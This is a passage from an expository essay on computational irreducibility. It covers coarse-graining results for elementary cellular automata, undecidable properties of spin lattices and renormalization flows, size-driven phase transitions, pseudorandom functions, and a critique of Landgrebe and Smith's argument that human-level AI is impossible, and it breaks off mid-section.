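Much of the debate concerns elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, black (1) or white (0), that all update together. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule gives the result for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is its eight results read in binary, so the results for rule 146 are 10010010.

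| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by their long-run behaviour. Class 1 rules, such as 128, bring the row to a steady state. Class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules, such as 30 and 146, produce rows that look random. Class 4 rules, such as 110, produce small structures that travel across a regular background and interact when they meet. Researchers have no agreed procedure for classifying a rule, so some cases are a matter of judgement. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

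Rule 90 shows why the claim that a system allows no shortcut needs testing. Some lists put it in class 3, and from a random start its rows look random, yet it has a shortcut. At each step, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. After two steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells two places away was black at the start. After four steps the same holds for the cells four places away, and so on for every power of 2. A million is the sum of seven powers of 2, so seven jumps can replace a million steps. The colour of a cell after a million steps depends only on whether an odd number of 128 particular starting cells were black.

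Nobody has found anything like this for rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. If irreducibility rules out useful levels of abstraction, rule 110 should not have any.

### A test on all 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and reported the work more fully in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They grouped the cells into blocks of N and looked for a projection, a table that assigns one colour to each possible block pattern. A projection succeeds if the coloured blocks themselves form a cellular automaton that takes one step for every N steps of the original. This is the commuting condition from the first section, and they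 required it to hold exactly for every starting row. They ignored projections that give every block the same colour.

There are 14 two-colour projections for blocks of two cells, 65,534 for blocks of four, and over four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all of them up to blocks of four. They also used a second method that allows more colours. It merges two block patterns, then keeps merging any others that the condition forces together until the condition holds. The attempt fails if all the patterns merge into one.

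Rule 146 gives an example that one can check by hand. Israeli and Goldenfeld use blocks of three and count a block as black only if all three cells are black. The rule makes a cell black in three cases: 111, 100 and 001. Suppose that three neighbouring cells have just turned black, and consider the five cells that determined them, in three overlapping triples:

- If the first triple was 111, the second began with 11. The only pattern on the list that begins this way is 111, so the second triple was all black, and by the same reasoning so was the third.
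- If the first triple was 100, the second began with 00 and must have been 001. The third then began with 01, and no pattern on the list does.
- If the first triple was 001, the second began with 01, which is again impossible.

So three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the start. This condition is rule 128, so the blocks of a class 3 rule exactly follow a class 1 rule.

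Using both methods, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some from every class. They failed with the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They never found a simple rule that coarse-graining turned into a complex one.

### How much the coarse versions keep

The coarse version of rule 146 leaves very little to predict. In a random starting row, one block in eight is all black. After three steps the share is one in 512, and after six it is one in 32,768. The coarse picture soon becomes almost entirely white, while the underlying cells keep forming random-looking rows. Rule 128 correctly describes how solid black regions shrink but leaves out everything that made rule 146 look complex.

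Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two ways of losing information. In the first, the discarded detail is irrelevant because its effects on the system soon disappear. In the second, the detail changes the future of many cells but never affects the summary. For example, if a chaotic system can end up in either of two regions and stay there, a summary that records only the region may be perfectly predictable, even though it discards details that strongly affect the system's path. The step from rule 146 to rule 128 is of the second kind. When Israeli and Goldenfeld altered a small segment of the starting row, the effects spread without limit, but the coarse picture stayed the same.

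Summaries that drop only irrelevant detail remove much less. For rule 146, such a summary can leave out two of the 64 patterns in blocks of six, and 652 of the 2,048 in blocks of 11. The resulting automaton is as complex as the original. If a graded sequence of approximations exists for rule 146, it should include useful steps between this modest reduction and the nearly blank picture of rule 128.

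Rule 184 has a more informative summary, though it was never among the hard cases. It is a simple model of one-lane traffic, where a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of two and record only how many cars each block contains. The resulting three-colour automaton shows stretches of empty road, moving traffic and jams.

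| Rule | Block size | Colour of a block | Coarse rule | What the coarse rule describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2 | black if the two cells match | 150 | overall shape of large structures |
| 146 | 3 | black if all three cells are black | 128 | shrinking of solid black regions |
| 184 | 2 | one of three colours, for 0, 1 or 2 cars | a three-colour rule | empty road, moving traffic and jams |
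| 110 | 5 | black if the pattern is 01010 | 0 | absence of 01010 after the start |

Rule 110 matters most because it is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proven irreducible. They coarse-grained it to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. This works because the pattern 01010 can appear only in rule 110's starting row. If only the block 01010 counts as black, every block is white after the first coarse step and stays white. The coarse-grained rule perfectly predicts that this pattern will not return, but it predicts nothing else. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the result trivial.

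They also found summaries of rule 110 that drop only irrelevant detail. With blocks of 12 cells, these eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns. A program can also save work by leaving patterns that never recur out of its tables after the first few steps. With blocks of 21 cells, this cuts the table to about 3% of its full size. For any given block size, both savings reduce the work only by a constant factor. Wolfram calls this kind of saving superficial reducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld report no summaries of rule 110 between those that drop only irrelevant detail and rule 0.

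Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for better examples among universal automata with more colours. They took one designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which has 14 colours and a rule table with some entries left open, and filled those entries so that the cell keeps its colour. This gave them a four-colour summary that tracks three kinds of persistent structure. The summary is more informative than rule 0, but its cells never change. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an automaton whose cells each hold a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves a predictable system. This proves that an irreducible system can have a non-trivial predictable level, but only by combining two systems that don't affect each other.

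### The sixteen failures and the later searches

The tables for all 16 failures show that changing the colour of one particular neighbour always changes the result. Under rule 30, it is the left neighbour, because a cell turns black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. It is also the left neighbour under rule 45, and the right neighbour under rules 106 and 154.

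It follows that every pattern can recur. Under rule 30, a row that leads to a given pattern can be built from right to left, starting with two cells of any colour and giving each new cell whichever colour produces the required result. Because no pattern is ever missing, none of the 16 rules can reduce to rule 0 at any block size.

The score of 240 out of 256 therefore mostly shows that few elementary rules, only 30, can produce every pattern. Fourteen of these are additive rules such as rule 90, or additive rules with the results reversed, and their special arithmetic makes them easy to coarse-grain. The other 16 are exactly the failures. Each of the remaining 226 rules has some pattern it can never produce, so it would count as a success even if rule 0 were its only coarse version. Some of the 226, such as rules 146 and 184, have better ones.

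The failures don't closely match complexity either. They include rule 154 and its variants, which belong to class 2, whose behaviour is supposed to be simple. A rule might have no exact summary in blocks and still allow some other shortcut. Even rule 30 is easy to predict in one respect. If independent fair coin tosses set the colours of the starting row, every later row also has the statistics of fair coin tosses, because flipping the left neighbour's colour always flips the new cell's colour. We can therefore predict how often any short pattern will appear (type prediction), but there is no known shortcut for predicting the colour of a particular distant cell (token prediction).

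In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether the 16 failures came from limited computing power or something more fundamental, but by 2006 they suspected limited computing power. In *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata* (2014), Magiera and Dzwinel developed a faster search and found that the ratio of rules with a coarse version to rules without one rises strongly with block size.

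Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for every possible transition from one elementary rule to another, with blocks of up to seven cells. At size seven there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ projections, and a brute-force search would take about 10²⁸ years at a millisecond each. Their program completed the whole search on a laptop by assigning colours to block patterns one at a time and abandoning a partial assignment as soon as it broke the commuting condition. For example, suppose the program is testing whether rule 196 can be coarse-grained to rule 192 with blocks of two, and has made 00 white and 01 black. Under rule 196, the row 00 01 00 still has 01 in the middle after two steps, so the middle block should be black, but rule 192 turns a black cell between two white cells white. The program can therefore skip every projection that includes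 those two choices.

Song and Grochow found 56 new transitions at sizes five and six and none at size seven. Most of the coarse rules are dull. In their list, 32 of the 56 transitions lead to rules 0 and 255, which turn the whole row one colour. Another 20 lead to rules under which cells keep their colour, flip it at every step or pass it to a neighbour. The last four lead to rule 128 or its black-and-white reversal. Twenty rules had no two-colour coarse version up to size seven: the original 16, plus rules 37, 91, 164 and 218, which Israeli and Goldenfeld had already coarse-grained by other means.

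As of 2020, nobody had settled whether the 16 rules can be coarse-grained. Song and Grochow cite *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found* (Dzwinel and Magiera, 2015) but still list the question as open. They add that the field needs a mathematical method for proving that no coarse-graining exists at any block size. A failed search up to size seven can't rule out success at a larger size. Even such a proof would not establish irreducibility in Wolfram's sense, because it would rule out only exact summaries of neighbouring cells, not every fast method of calculation.

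### Whether larger scales are simpler

Israeli and Goldenfeld make the much broader claim that almost every cellular automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. They start by observing that, with blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a valid two-colour projection, while only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata do.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's explanation is that an automaton made by grouping cells is far from random. For blocks of four, its full rule table has 4,096 entries of four bits each, or 16,384 bits. But eight bits specify the original rule, and a short program can generate the full table from them. As blocks grow, the table becomes enormous while the shortest program that generates it hardly changes. They conjecture that this simplicity makes valid projections more and more likely. They say they can't prove it and rely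 on two numerical experiments.

In one experiment, Israeli and Goldenfeld generated 10,000 automata for each combination of block size and number of colours and checked whether each had a block pattern that could never recur. The share with such a pattern approached 100% as blocks grew. This supports the claim that almost all automata have a coarse version, but only because a reduction to rule 0 counts. In the other, more interesting experiment, they generated random rule tables with limited information content and looked for two-colour projections. The success rate approached 100% as the information content fell, even when they excluded trivial cases by requiring half the patterns to be black and half white. Many of the automata behaved in complex ways. But the tables were artificial, so applying the result to large blocks of ordinary automata requires extrapolation.

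The argument also depends on one short rule applying to every cell. If each cell had its own rule, the shortest description would grow with the number of cells. Neurons differ from one another, as do people, so the argument gives much less reason to expect simple large-scale behaviour in brains and societies.

*From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), a preprint, treats successful coarse-grainings as exceptions that depend on special structure such as symmetry. Its main example is a universal automaton that imitates a simple computer reading a tape, with a summary that records only the symbol being read at each step. Given a suitable starting row, any sequence of symbols can appear in the summary, and most sequences have no description much shorter than themselves. So knowing all the micro-level rules doesn't guarantee a concise law for the summary. This is correct, but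 the example uses one badly chosen summary and doesn't show that the same automaton has no better one. The preprint also requires a short description of a particular history, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld require only some exact level that isn't constant.

### Irreducibility and weak emergence

Some philosophers have used irreducibility to explain why the behaviour of a whole can surprise even someone who knows everything about its parts. Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if the parts and their interactions fully determine it, but one can derive it only by simulating them. A pendulum's swing isn't weakly emergent, because the formula x(t) = A cos(ωt) gives its position at any time t from the size A and frequency ω of the swing. The position of a ball in a pinball machine seems to have no such formula, though it's possible that nobody has found it yet. Bedau argues that if a process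 is computationally irreducible, there is no such formula to find.

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that irreducibility doesn't guarantee this. He notes that Wolfram never precisely defines "as many steps of computation", and he considers several exact definitions. On one reading, no single algorithm can answer certain questions about a universal automaton for every starting row. But different algorithms might still answer them for most of the rows anyone cares about.

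Another definition of irreducibility compares how fast the work of prediction grows. Suppose bacteria double every generation, starting from one. A program that adds the new bacteria one by one needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n. A program that doubles the total needs n steps, and repeated squaring needs roughly log n. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye call a process irreducible, roughly, if no program's work grows more slowly than that of step-by-step simulation and every alternative must pass through something close to each intermediate state. But growth rates only determine which program is faster in the long run. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes a wasteful version of the doubling program that is slower than one-by-one addition until about generation ten. Two programs with the same growth rate can also differ a thousandfold in speed, so a forecast could run a thousand times faster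 than the system, and be extremely useful, without refuting irreducibility on this definition.

A third reading of irreducibility is based on problems for which every known exact method becomes impossibly slow as the problem grows, such as finding the shortest route through many towns. People routinely find approximate solutions to these problems. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that, on each reading, irreducibility rules out only prediction that covers every case, extends over unlimited time or is perfectly precise, and that no successful science meets those standards.

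He presents Bedau with a dilemma. If emergence means that perfect prediction requires simulation, every natural process is emergent, so the term doesn't distinguish between them. If imperfect prediction without simulation is enough to make a process non-emergent, irreducibility no longer guarantees that anything is emergent. Bedau has suggested that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda has tried to measure them by the amount of simulation a derivation needs. But Hovda accepts that this amount may depend on the formal language used to describe the system.

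Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that irreducibility alone doesn't make a system unpredictable in practice. He goes too far when he says that a coarse-grained view of a cellular automaton always removes irreducibility, however one defines it. His example reduces rule 110 to rule 0, which removes irreducibility only by discarding almost everything rule 110 does. The summaries of rule 110 that keep its long-run behaviour are as complex as the original. For rule 30, Israeli and Goldenfeld found no exact block summary.

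## Systems proved to resist approximation

Nobody has proved that rule 30 lacks a coarse version, but physicists and computer scientists have proved that some other systems resist approximation. These proofs are the strongest formal objections to the claim that complex systems can always be approximated. Some show that no algorithm can compute certain large-scale quantities. Others show that, for certain systems, someone who knows almost everything predicts no better than someone who knows nothing.

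### From Anderson's slogan to a theorem

The title of physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) became the debate's slogan. Anderson accepted that everything obeys a few fundamental laws, but denied that this lets anyone "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe" (quoted in Verma's *Microscopic laws vs. Macroscopic laws*, 2019). Verma's own examples come from fluids. Heat would take more than a day to diffuse one metre through still air, but currents in a real room carry it that far in about ten seconds. Verma says that deriving this from the motion of individual particles isn't practical. Such examples show that some derivations are hard, but they don't prove that any are impossible.

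In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) set out to prove an impossibility, starting from the halting problem. No algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, a program could run that algorithm on its own code and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

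The proof turns a magnet into a computer. Gu and colleagues use the Ising model, with spins of 0 or 1 on a square grid, and consider its ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy. With the right interactions, a small block of spins acts as a logic gate. For example, suppose three spins a, b and c have the energy

E = 3 − 2a − 2b − 3c + ab + 2ac + 2bc.

| a | b | Energy if c = 0 | Energy if c = 1 | Lowest-energy c |
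|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If something holds a and b in place, the lowest energy makes c equal 0 only when both are 1. This is a NAND gate, and enough NAND gates can make any logic circuit. (Three sites on a square grid can't all be neighbours, so a real block needs extra spins to carry copies.)

Gu and colleagues repeat one pattern of blocks across an infinite grid. A magnetic field along one edge sets the starting row of a cellular automaton, and each successive layer of blocks computes the next row. The ground state therefore contains the automaton's whole history, with distance from the edge representing time. If the automaton is universal, like rule 110, the magnet can run any program.

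They then make the program's output visible at large scale by replacing some of the blocks with much larger "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1 depending on the input bit. The magnetisation, the share of spins in state 1, then depends almost entirely on how many of the automaton's cells are alive on average over all time. In some universal automata, that average depends on the result of the computation, so an algorithm that gave the magnetisation of every such lattice would also answer undecidable questions about programs.

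Rounding the answer doesn't help, because the proof covers any quantity that would rule out even one range of values for such an average. It also covers the correlations between distant spins. The spins completely determine the magnetisation, so it supervenes on them in the sense used in the first section, but no general method can derive it from their interactions.

The theorem is about a whole family of periodic Ising lattices, and Gu and colleagues accept that physicists can solve many of them. They add that, whatever axioms one starts from, at least one lattice has a magnetisation that nobody can prove. Otherwise a computer could find every answer by listing all possible proofs, which would be an algorithm of the kind the theorem rules out. They also suggest that the three-dimensional Ising model may have no known formula because none exists. Even if that's right, the model isn't a good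 example of resistance to approximation, because physicists estimate its properties very accurately by simulation.

### A renormalization flow that no algorithm can follow

Renormalization, the repeated averaging that explains why most details of a magnet stop mattering, can fail for the same reason. Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021), in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, study a grid of quantum spins whose interactions contain a number φ, which serves as the input to a program. In the ground state of one part of the system, the spins form increasingly large nested squares. The top edge of each square holds a record of the program running for as long as the space allows. If the program halts within that space, the square has extra energy.

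If the program never halts, no square incurs a penalty. If it halts, all sufficiently large squares incur one, and the total penalty grows with the area of the sample. Whether the program halts therefore determines which of two phases the system is in. In one phase, disturbing the system takes at least a fixed amount of energy, however large the sample, while in the other an arbitrarily small amount is enough.

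Watson and colleagues merge the spins in blocks of two by two, and each round of merging is easy to compute. After the first few rounds, one coefficient in the merged rules equals −2ᵏ at round k, and it follows this formula forever if the program never halts. If the program halts, an extra positive term eventually appears and grows about fourfold per round. The original term only doubles, so the new one comes to dominate, and the system moves toward a different fixed point. No algorithm can determine in general whether or when the extra term will appear.

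This system is harder to predict than a chaotic one because even exact starting values don't help. In a chaotic flow, more digits of the starting values give a longer forecast, and exact values would in principle give a forecast of any length. Two versions of this system with almost identical φ can stay close for an unpredictable number of rounds before they suddenly separate, so a difference that has had no effect for a thousand rounds may still have one later.

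Watson and colleagues call their model "highly artificial". Each site needs an enormous number of possible states, and the interaction strengths depend on both φ and the number of binary digits in φ. They think natural materials are unlikely to have either feature.

### Systems that change character at an enormous size

A scientist who can't derive a system's large-scale behaviour may study small samples, then larger ones, and extrapolate. In *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015), Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues construct square sheets of quantum spins for which extrapolation gives the wrong answer. Below a threshold width, each spin in the ground state has a definite value, as in an ordinary magnet. Above it, the sheet has the ground state of the toric code, in which entanglement links spins across the whole sheet.

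In the version with seven states per site, the spins below the threshold form a coloured pattern in which different rows repeat every 3, 4 and 7 columns. The three cycles finish together only every 84 columns, the lowest common multiple of 3, 4 and 7, and the interactions give an energy penalty to the arrangement that appears when they do. On a sheet up to 84 sites wide, the pattern can avoid this penalty and has the lowest energy. On a wider sheet the penalty is unavoidable, so the toric code has the lowest energy instead.

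For versions with nine or more states per site, the sheet contains a small computer that runs for as long as possible before halting, and the penalty applies when it halts. The longest-running five-state machine known takes about 47 million steps to halt. The last column of this table assumes sites are 0.3 nanometres apart, roughly the distance between atoms in a solid.

| States per site | Threshold width in sites | Width of the sheet |
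|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 4.5 nanometres |
| 7 | 84 | 25 nanometres |
| 8 | 420 | 126 nanometres |
| 9 | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 1 centimetre |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ | far wider than the observable universe |

Smaller sheets show no sign of the change, because the energy needed to disturb the system stays the same up to the threshold. The model doesn't require finely tuned interaction strengths. The effect also survives at temperatures above absolute zero, so an experiment could in principle detect it.

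Extrapolating from samples fails for these models, but calculation sometimes works. Someone who knew the rules of the seven-state version could work out its threshold of 84 in a minute. For the versions with built-in computers, the threshold grows faster than any computable function of the number of states, so there is no general formula for it. Bausch and colleagues think such behaviour is unlikely in the systems physicists usually simulate, but they say only a specialised analysis could rule it out with certainty.

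### The reply that real systems are finite

The philosopher of physics Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that infinite systems are a convenience. His example is a magnet with N sites whose magnetisation rises from −1 to +1 as the external field increases. In a simplified version, the graph of magnetisation against field is a steep line with slope N for a finite magnet and has a sudden jump only for an infinite one. But at a given field, a magnet with 10²³ sites has almost exactly the same magnetisation as an infinite magnet. The infinite model is therefore accurate enough for real magnets, which are finite, and it is easier to use.

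This reply largely removes the obstacle posed by the undecidability results. If the lattice of Gu and colleagues has a million layers, running the automaton for a million steps gives its magnetisation. This may take a long time, which is the problem of irreducibility from the previous section, but the answer is computable. A sheet of 10²³ spins shrinks to a single block after about 38 rounds of merging two-by-two blocks, and a computer can work out every round.

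Gu and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that concepts such as phase transitions apply only to infinite systems, yet are essential for understanding real ones. But the water in a kettle boils even though it contains finitely many molecules. Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal to count a finite system as having a phase transition if its infinite version has one, perhaps only when the finite system is large enough. On this view, the infinite limit is useful because large finite systems behave almost like it. If they don't, the limit is a bad model of them, and we can learn little about them from its undecidable properties.

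Butterfield's reply only partly applies to the size-driven transitions, because they happen at finite sizes (84, 420 and 33 million). His defence of infinite models assumes that a quantity that has settled by 10²³ sites will stay close to that value at larger sizes. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, also judge whether a large system has a phase transition by checking whether ever larger systems converge on the infinite system's behaviour. But sheets with eight states per site would seem to have settled at every width up to 420, and then change completely.

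The ten-state version has the same problem, because no real sheet could be large enough to reach its threshold. Small samples therefore give the right answer for every sheet that could exist, while the infinite limit is misleading. Butterfield warns that such models break down at cosmic sizes anyway, because they leave out gravity.

### Knowing 19 votes out of 20

The results so far involve vast systems or endless computations, but a much smaller system can also resist approximation. Suppose 20 people each vote yes or no by tossing a fair coin, and an observer wants to know whether the number of yes votes is odd or even (its parity). After seeing 19 votes, she still has a 50% chance of being right, because the last vote decides the parity and is equally likely to be yes or no. For comparison, the table shows how well she could estimate the number of yes votes.

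| Votes known | Typical error in the number of yes votes | Chance of guessing the parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 50% |
| 15 | 1.1 | 50% |
| 19 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 100% |

The estimate of the total improves with each vote, but the guess about its parity doesn't improve until the last one, even though parity is easy to compute from the full record. Similarly, in rule 90, someone who knows all but one of the starting cells that determine a later cell's colour can't guess that colour better than chance.

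The example depends on the coins being fair. If each person votes yes with probability 90%, an observer who has seen 19 votes can guess the parity correctly 90% of the time, and one who has seen ten is right 55% of the time. The example also depends on what the observer records. Summaries that leave out votes or round the total lose the exact parity. But if she uses a different coarse-graining, splitting the voters into two groups of ten and recording only the parity of each group, those two bits give the exact answer.

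### Pseudorandom functions

If one unproved assumption holds, cryptographers can build systems for which an outsider can't find any such summary in a reasonable time. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published the classic construction in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986).

The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure that stretches a short random string of bits into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Suppose the generator doubles the length, and the owner of the system picks a secret key of 128 random bits. The generator turns this key into 256 bits. To compute the function's value for a 128-bit input, the owner reads the input's bits one at a time. If the first bit is 0, she keeps the left half of the 256 bits, and if it is 1, she keeps the right half. She then feeds that half back into the generator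 and uses the next bit to choose again. The half she keeps after the last bit is the function's value. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, but computing the value for any one of them takes only 128 rounds.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could efficiently distinguish this function from a table of truly random entries could also break the generator. This holds even if they choose which entries to see. Predicting unseen entries would be one way to distinguish the two, because nobody can predict the entries of a truly random table.

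A device could show one bit a day, the first bit of the function's value for that date. Its simple statistics would be easy to predict. About half the days would show a 1, and about one in eight three-day runs would show 101. Anyone with the key could calculate the bit for any future date in a fraction of a second. No efficient method should do noticeably better than 50% without the key, even with a long record of past days. Trying every key at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. An outsider can therefore have a very rough description or an exact one, but can't efficiently find a useful approximation in between.

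The device does have an excellent short model, since the key is only 128 bits long and the calculation is fast, but that model is hard to find from the device's behaviour. Two claims from the first section, that good descriptions exist and that people can find them, are therefore distinct. An engineer who opened the device might be able to read the key directly. Even part of the key would help, because someone who knew all but 20 bits would have only about a million possibilities to try.

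All this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. They exist if and only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient method can reverse for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes may be an example, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle a famous open problem by showing that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers accept the assumption mainly because the best candidate functions have survived decades of attacks. The theorem also describes what happens as keys get longer, so it doesn't guarantee that a 128-bit key is long enough.

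### Whether evolved or trained systems share these properties

One view is that these constructions are too artificial to tell us much about brains, economies or neural networks. Their designers chose every rule to produce the result, and many of the rules have to work exactly. Noise would ruin some of the constructions. If 1,000 people vote yes or no at random and an observer records each vote with 99% accuracy, she can closely estimate the number of yes votes, but her guess about whether that number is odd or even will be virtually no better than a coin toss. A noisy brain would have similar trouble using a signal that depended on whether an odd or even number of a thousand neurons fired.

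Evolution and training also tend to build systems through small changes that each help a little, so they are unlikely to produce a behaviour that is useless until all its parts are in place. This is a good reason to expect fewer such behaviours than a designer could produce, but it doesn't rule them out, because a complicated mechanism can evolve for one purpose and later serve another.

The opposing view is that any system containing a computer inherits the computer's unpredictability. Gu and colleagues argue for a version of this with what they call Rice's theorem for physical systems. Under the original theorem, no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, a non-trivial question about what the program does with its inputs, such as whether it squares them. Gu and colleagues extend this to any class of physical systems that can run arbitrary programs, as long as the quantity of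 interest depends on the program's output.

People can run programs with pencil and paper, though slowly. Modern societies also contain billions of computers, many of which use pseudorandom functions or similar methods to protect messages and payments. These systems are artificial but common, and people build them so that others can't predict their contents. A programmer could also add such a function to an AI system in a few lines of code.

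The inheritance argument is correct, but its condition about the output matters a great deal. If a national lottery picks its winners with a pseudorandom function, forecasters can't predict who will win, but they can still predict ticket sales and the total paid out, because these barely depend on the winning numbers. But if a government set its tax rate with the same function, national income might become unpredictable. Whether a society's unpredictable computations affect the quantities forecasters care about depends on how that society works, which can't be deduced from the theorems.

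## The case that minds and societies cannot be modelled

Other critics think that minds and societies resist modelling because of how they work, whether or not anyone runs a pseudorandom function inside them. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the boldest claim. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, or even of a crow. William Wimsatt, Friedrich Hayek and Donald Davidson make narrower claims, which are harder to refute.

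### An argument against human-level AI

Landgrebe and Smith define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the human world about as well as they do. In simplified form, their argument runs:

1. To build an AGI, engineers would have to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. To emulate a system, they would need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
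3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can build an AGI.

They say AGI is mathematically impossible, like an algorithm that solves the halting problem, rather than just beyond present technology, like a fusion reactor that produces more energy than it uses. If they are right, faster computers won't make it possible.

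Landgrebe and Smith accept that scientists can model parts of a complex system roughly. They rule out a model that is both "synoptic" and "adequate", by which they mean one good enough for engineers to build an AI that meets the requirements for emulating intelligence. In ordinary English, a synoptic model covers the whole system and an adequate one is accurate enough, but their critics disagree about how accurate that is. Jonathan Simon, reviewing their book in the philosophy journal *Dialectica*, takes the phrase to mean that the model's predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, takes "adequate" to mean perfect, and quotes a passage in which Landgrebe and Smith say that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks.

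Much depends on what counts as an adequate model. If the model must be perfect, then plausibly nobody will ever have one of the brain, but it is hard to see why an AGI would need one. An AGI may well need a model that is good enough for its task, but it is much harder to show that nobody can build that.

### Seven features of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Jonathan Simon lists the seven features by which they recognise a complex system:

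| Feature | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | elements, boundaries and kinds of interaction change | new industries appear and old ones close |
| Element-dependent interactions | elements have different roles, which can change | a bank and a bakery use a loan differently |
| Force overlay | all four basic physical forces act together | gravity, electromagnetism and both nuclear forces act in a brain |
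| Non-ergodicity | averages over possible states don't predict the system's path | one war can change a country for good |
| Drivenness | an energy supply keeps the system from settling down | an animal eats |
| Context-dependence | the border between system and environment keeps shifting | a conversation changes when someone joins it |
| Chaos | small initial differences can grow large | a slight breeze alters later weather |

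Non-ergodicity matters most to the formal argument, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). A process is ergodic if watching one instance for a long time gives the same averages as watching many instances at once. Throwing dice is ergodic because a thousand throws of one die average about the same as one throw each of a thousand dice. Tossing coins from a bag is not ergodic if half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Half of all tosses across the bag land heads, but each coin lands heads either always or never. The average for the bag is a poor guide to any coin in it, and an average over many people may be just as poor a guide to one person.

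If a trick coin always lands on the same side, an observer who has seen one toss can predict all the later ones. Non-ergodicity therefore rules out prediction by averaging over many cases, but not by other methods. Landgrebe and Smith need a harder case, such as coins that keep changing in ways that an observer cannot predict from earlier tosses.

Some of the other features also don't prevent modelling on their own. A refrigerator runs on a steady supply of energy, and engineers model it easily. The strong nuclear force holds together the nuclei in a pendulum, but the formula for the pendulum's swing leaves that force out. So the argument has to rest on the combination of features. Jonathan Simon grants that the weather has all seven, yet forecasters predict it usefully several days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith don't deny this. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), a reply to the philosopher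 Anders Søgaard, they say that machines can at best emulate the mind partially, as a forecast partially emulates the weather.

It is also uncertain whether the brain has all seven features. Jonathan Simon notes that researchers still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is. Rapaport objects to how Landgrebe and Smith define complex systems, which they describe as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. If that is what "complex" means, complex systems resist modelling almost by definition, and Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that the brain is complex in this sense.

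### What nobody has done and what nobody can do

Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith infer that no method could work from the claim that no known method works. They argue that each existing kind of model falls short, but they have no proof by contradiction like the one for the halting problem.

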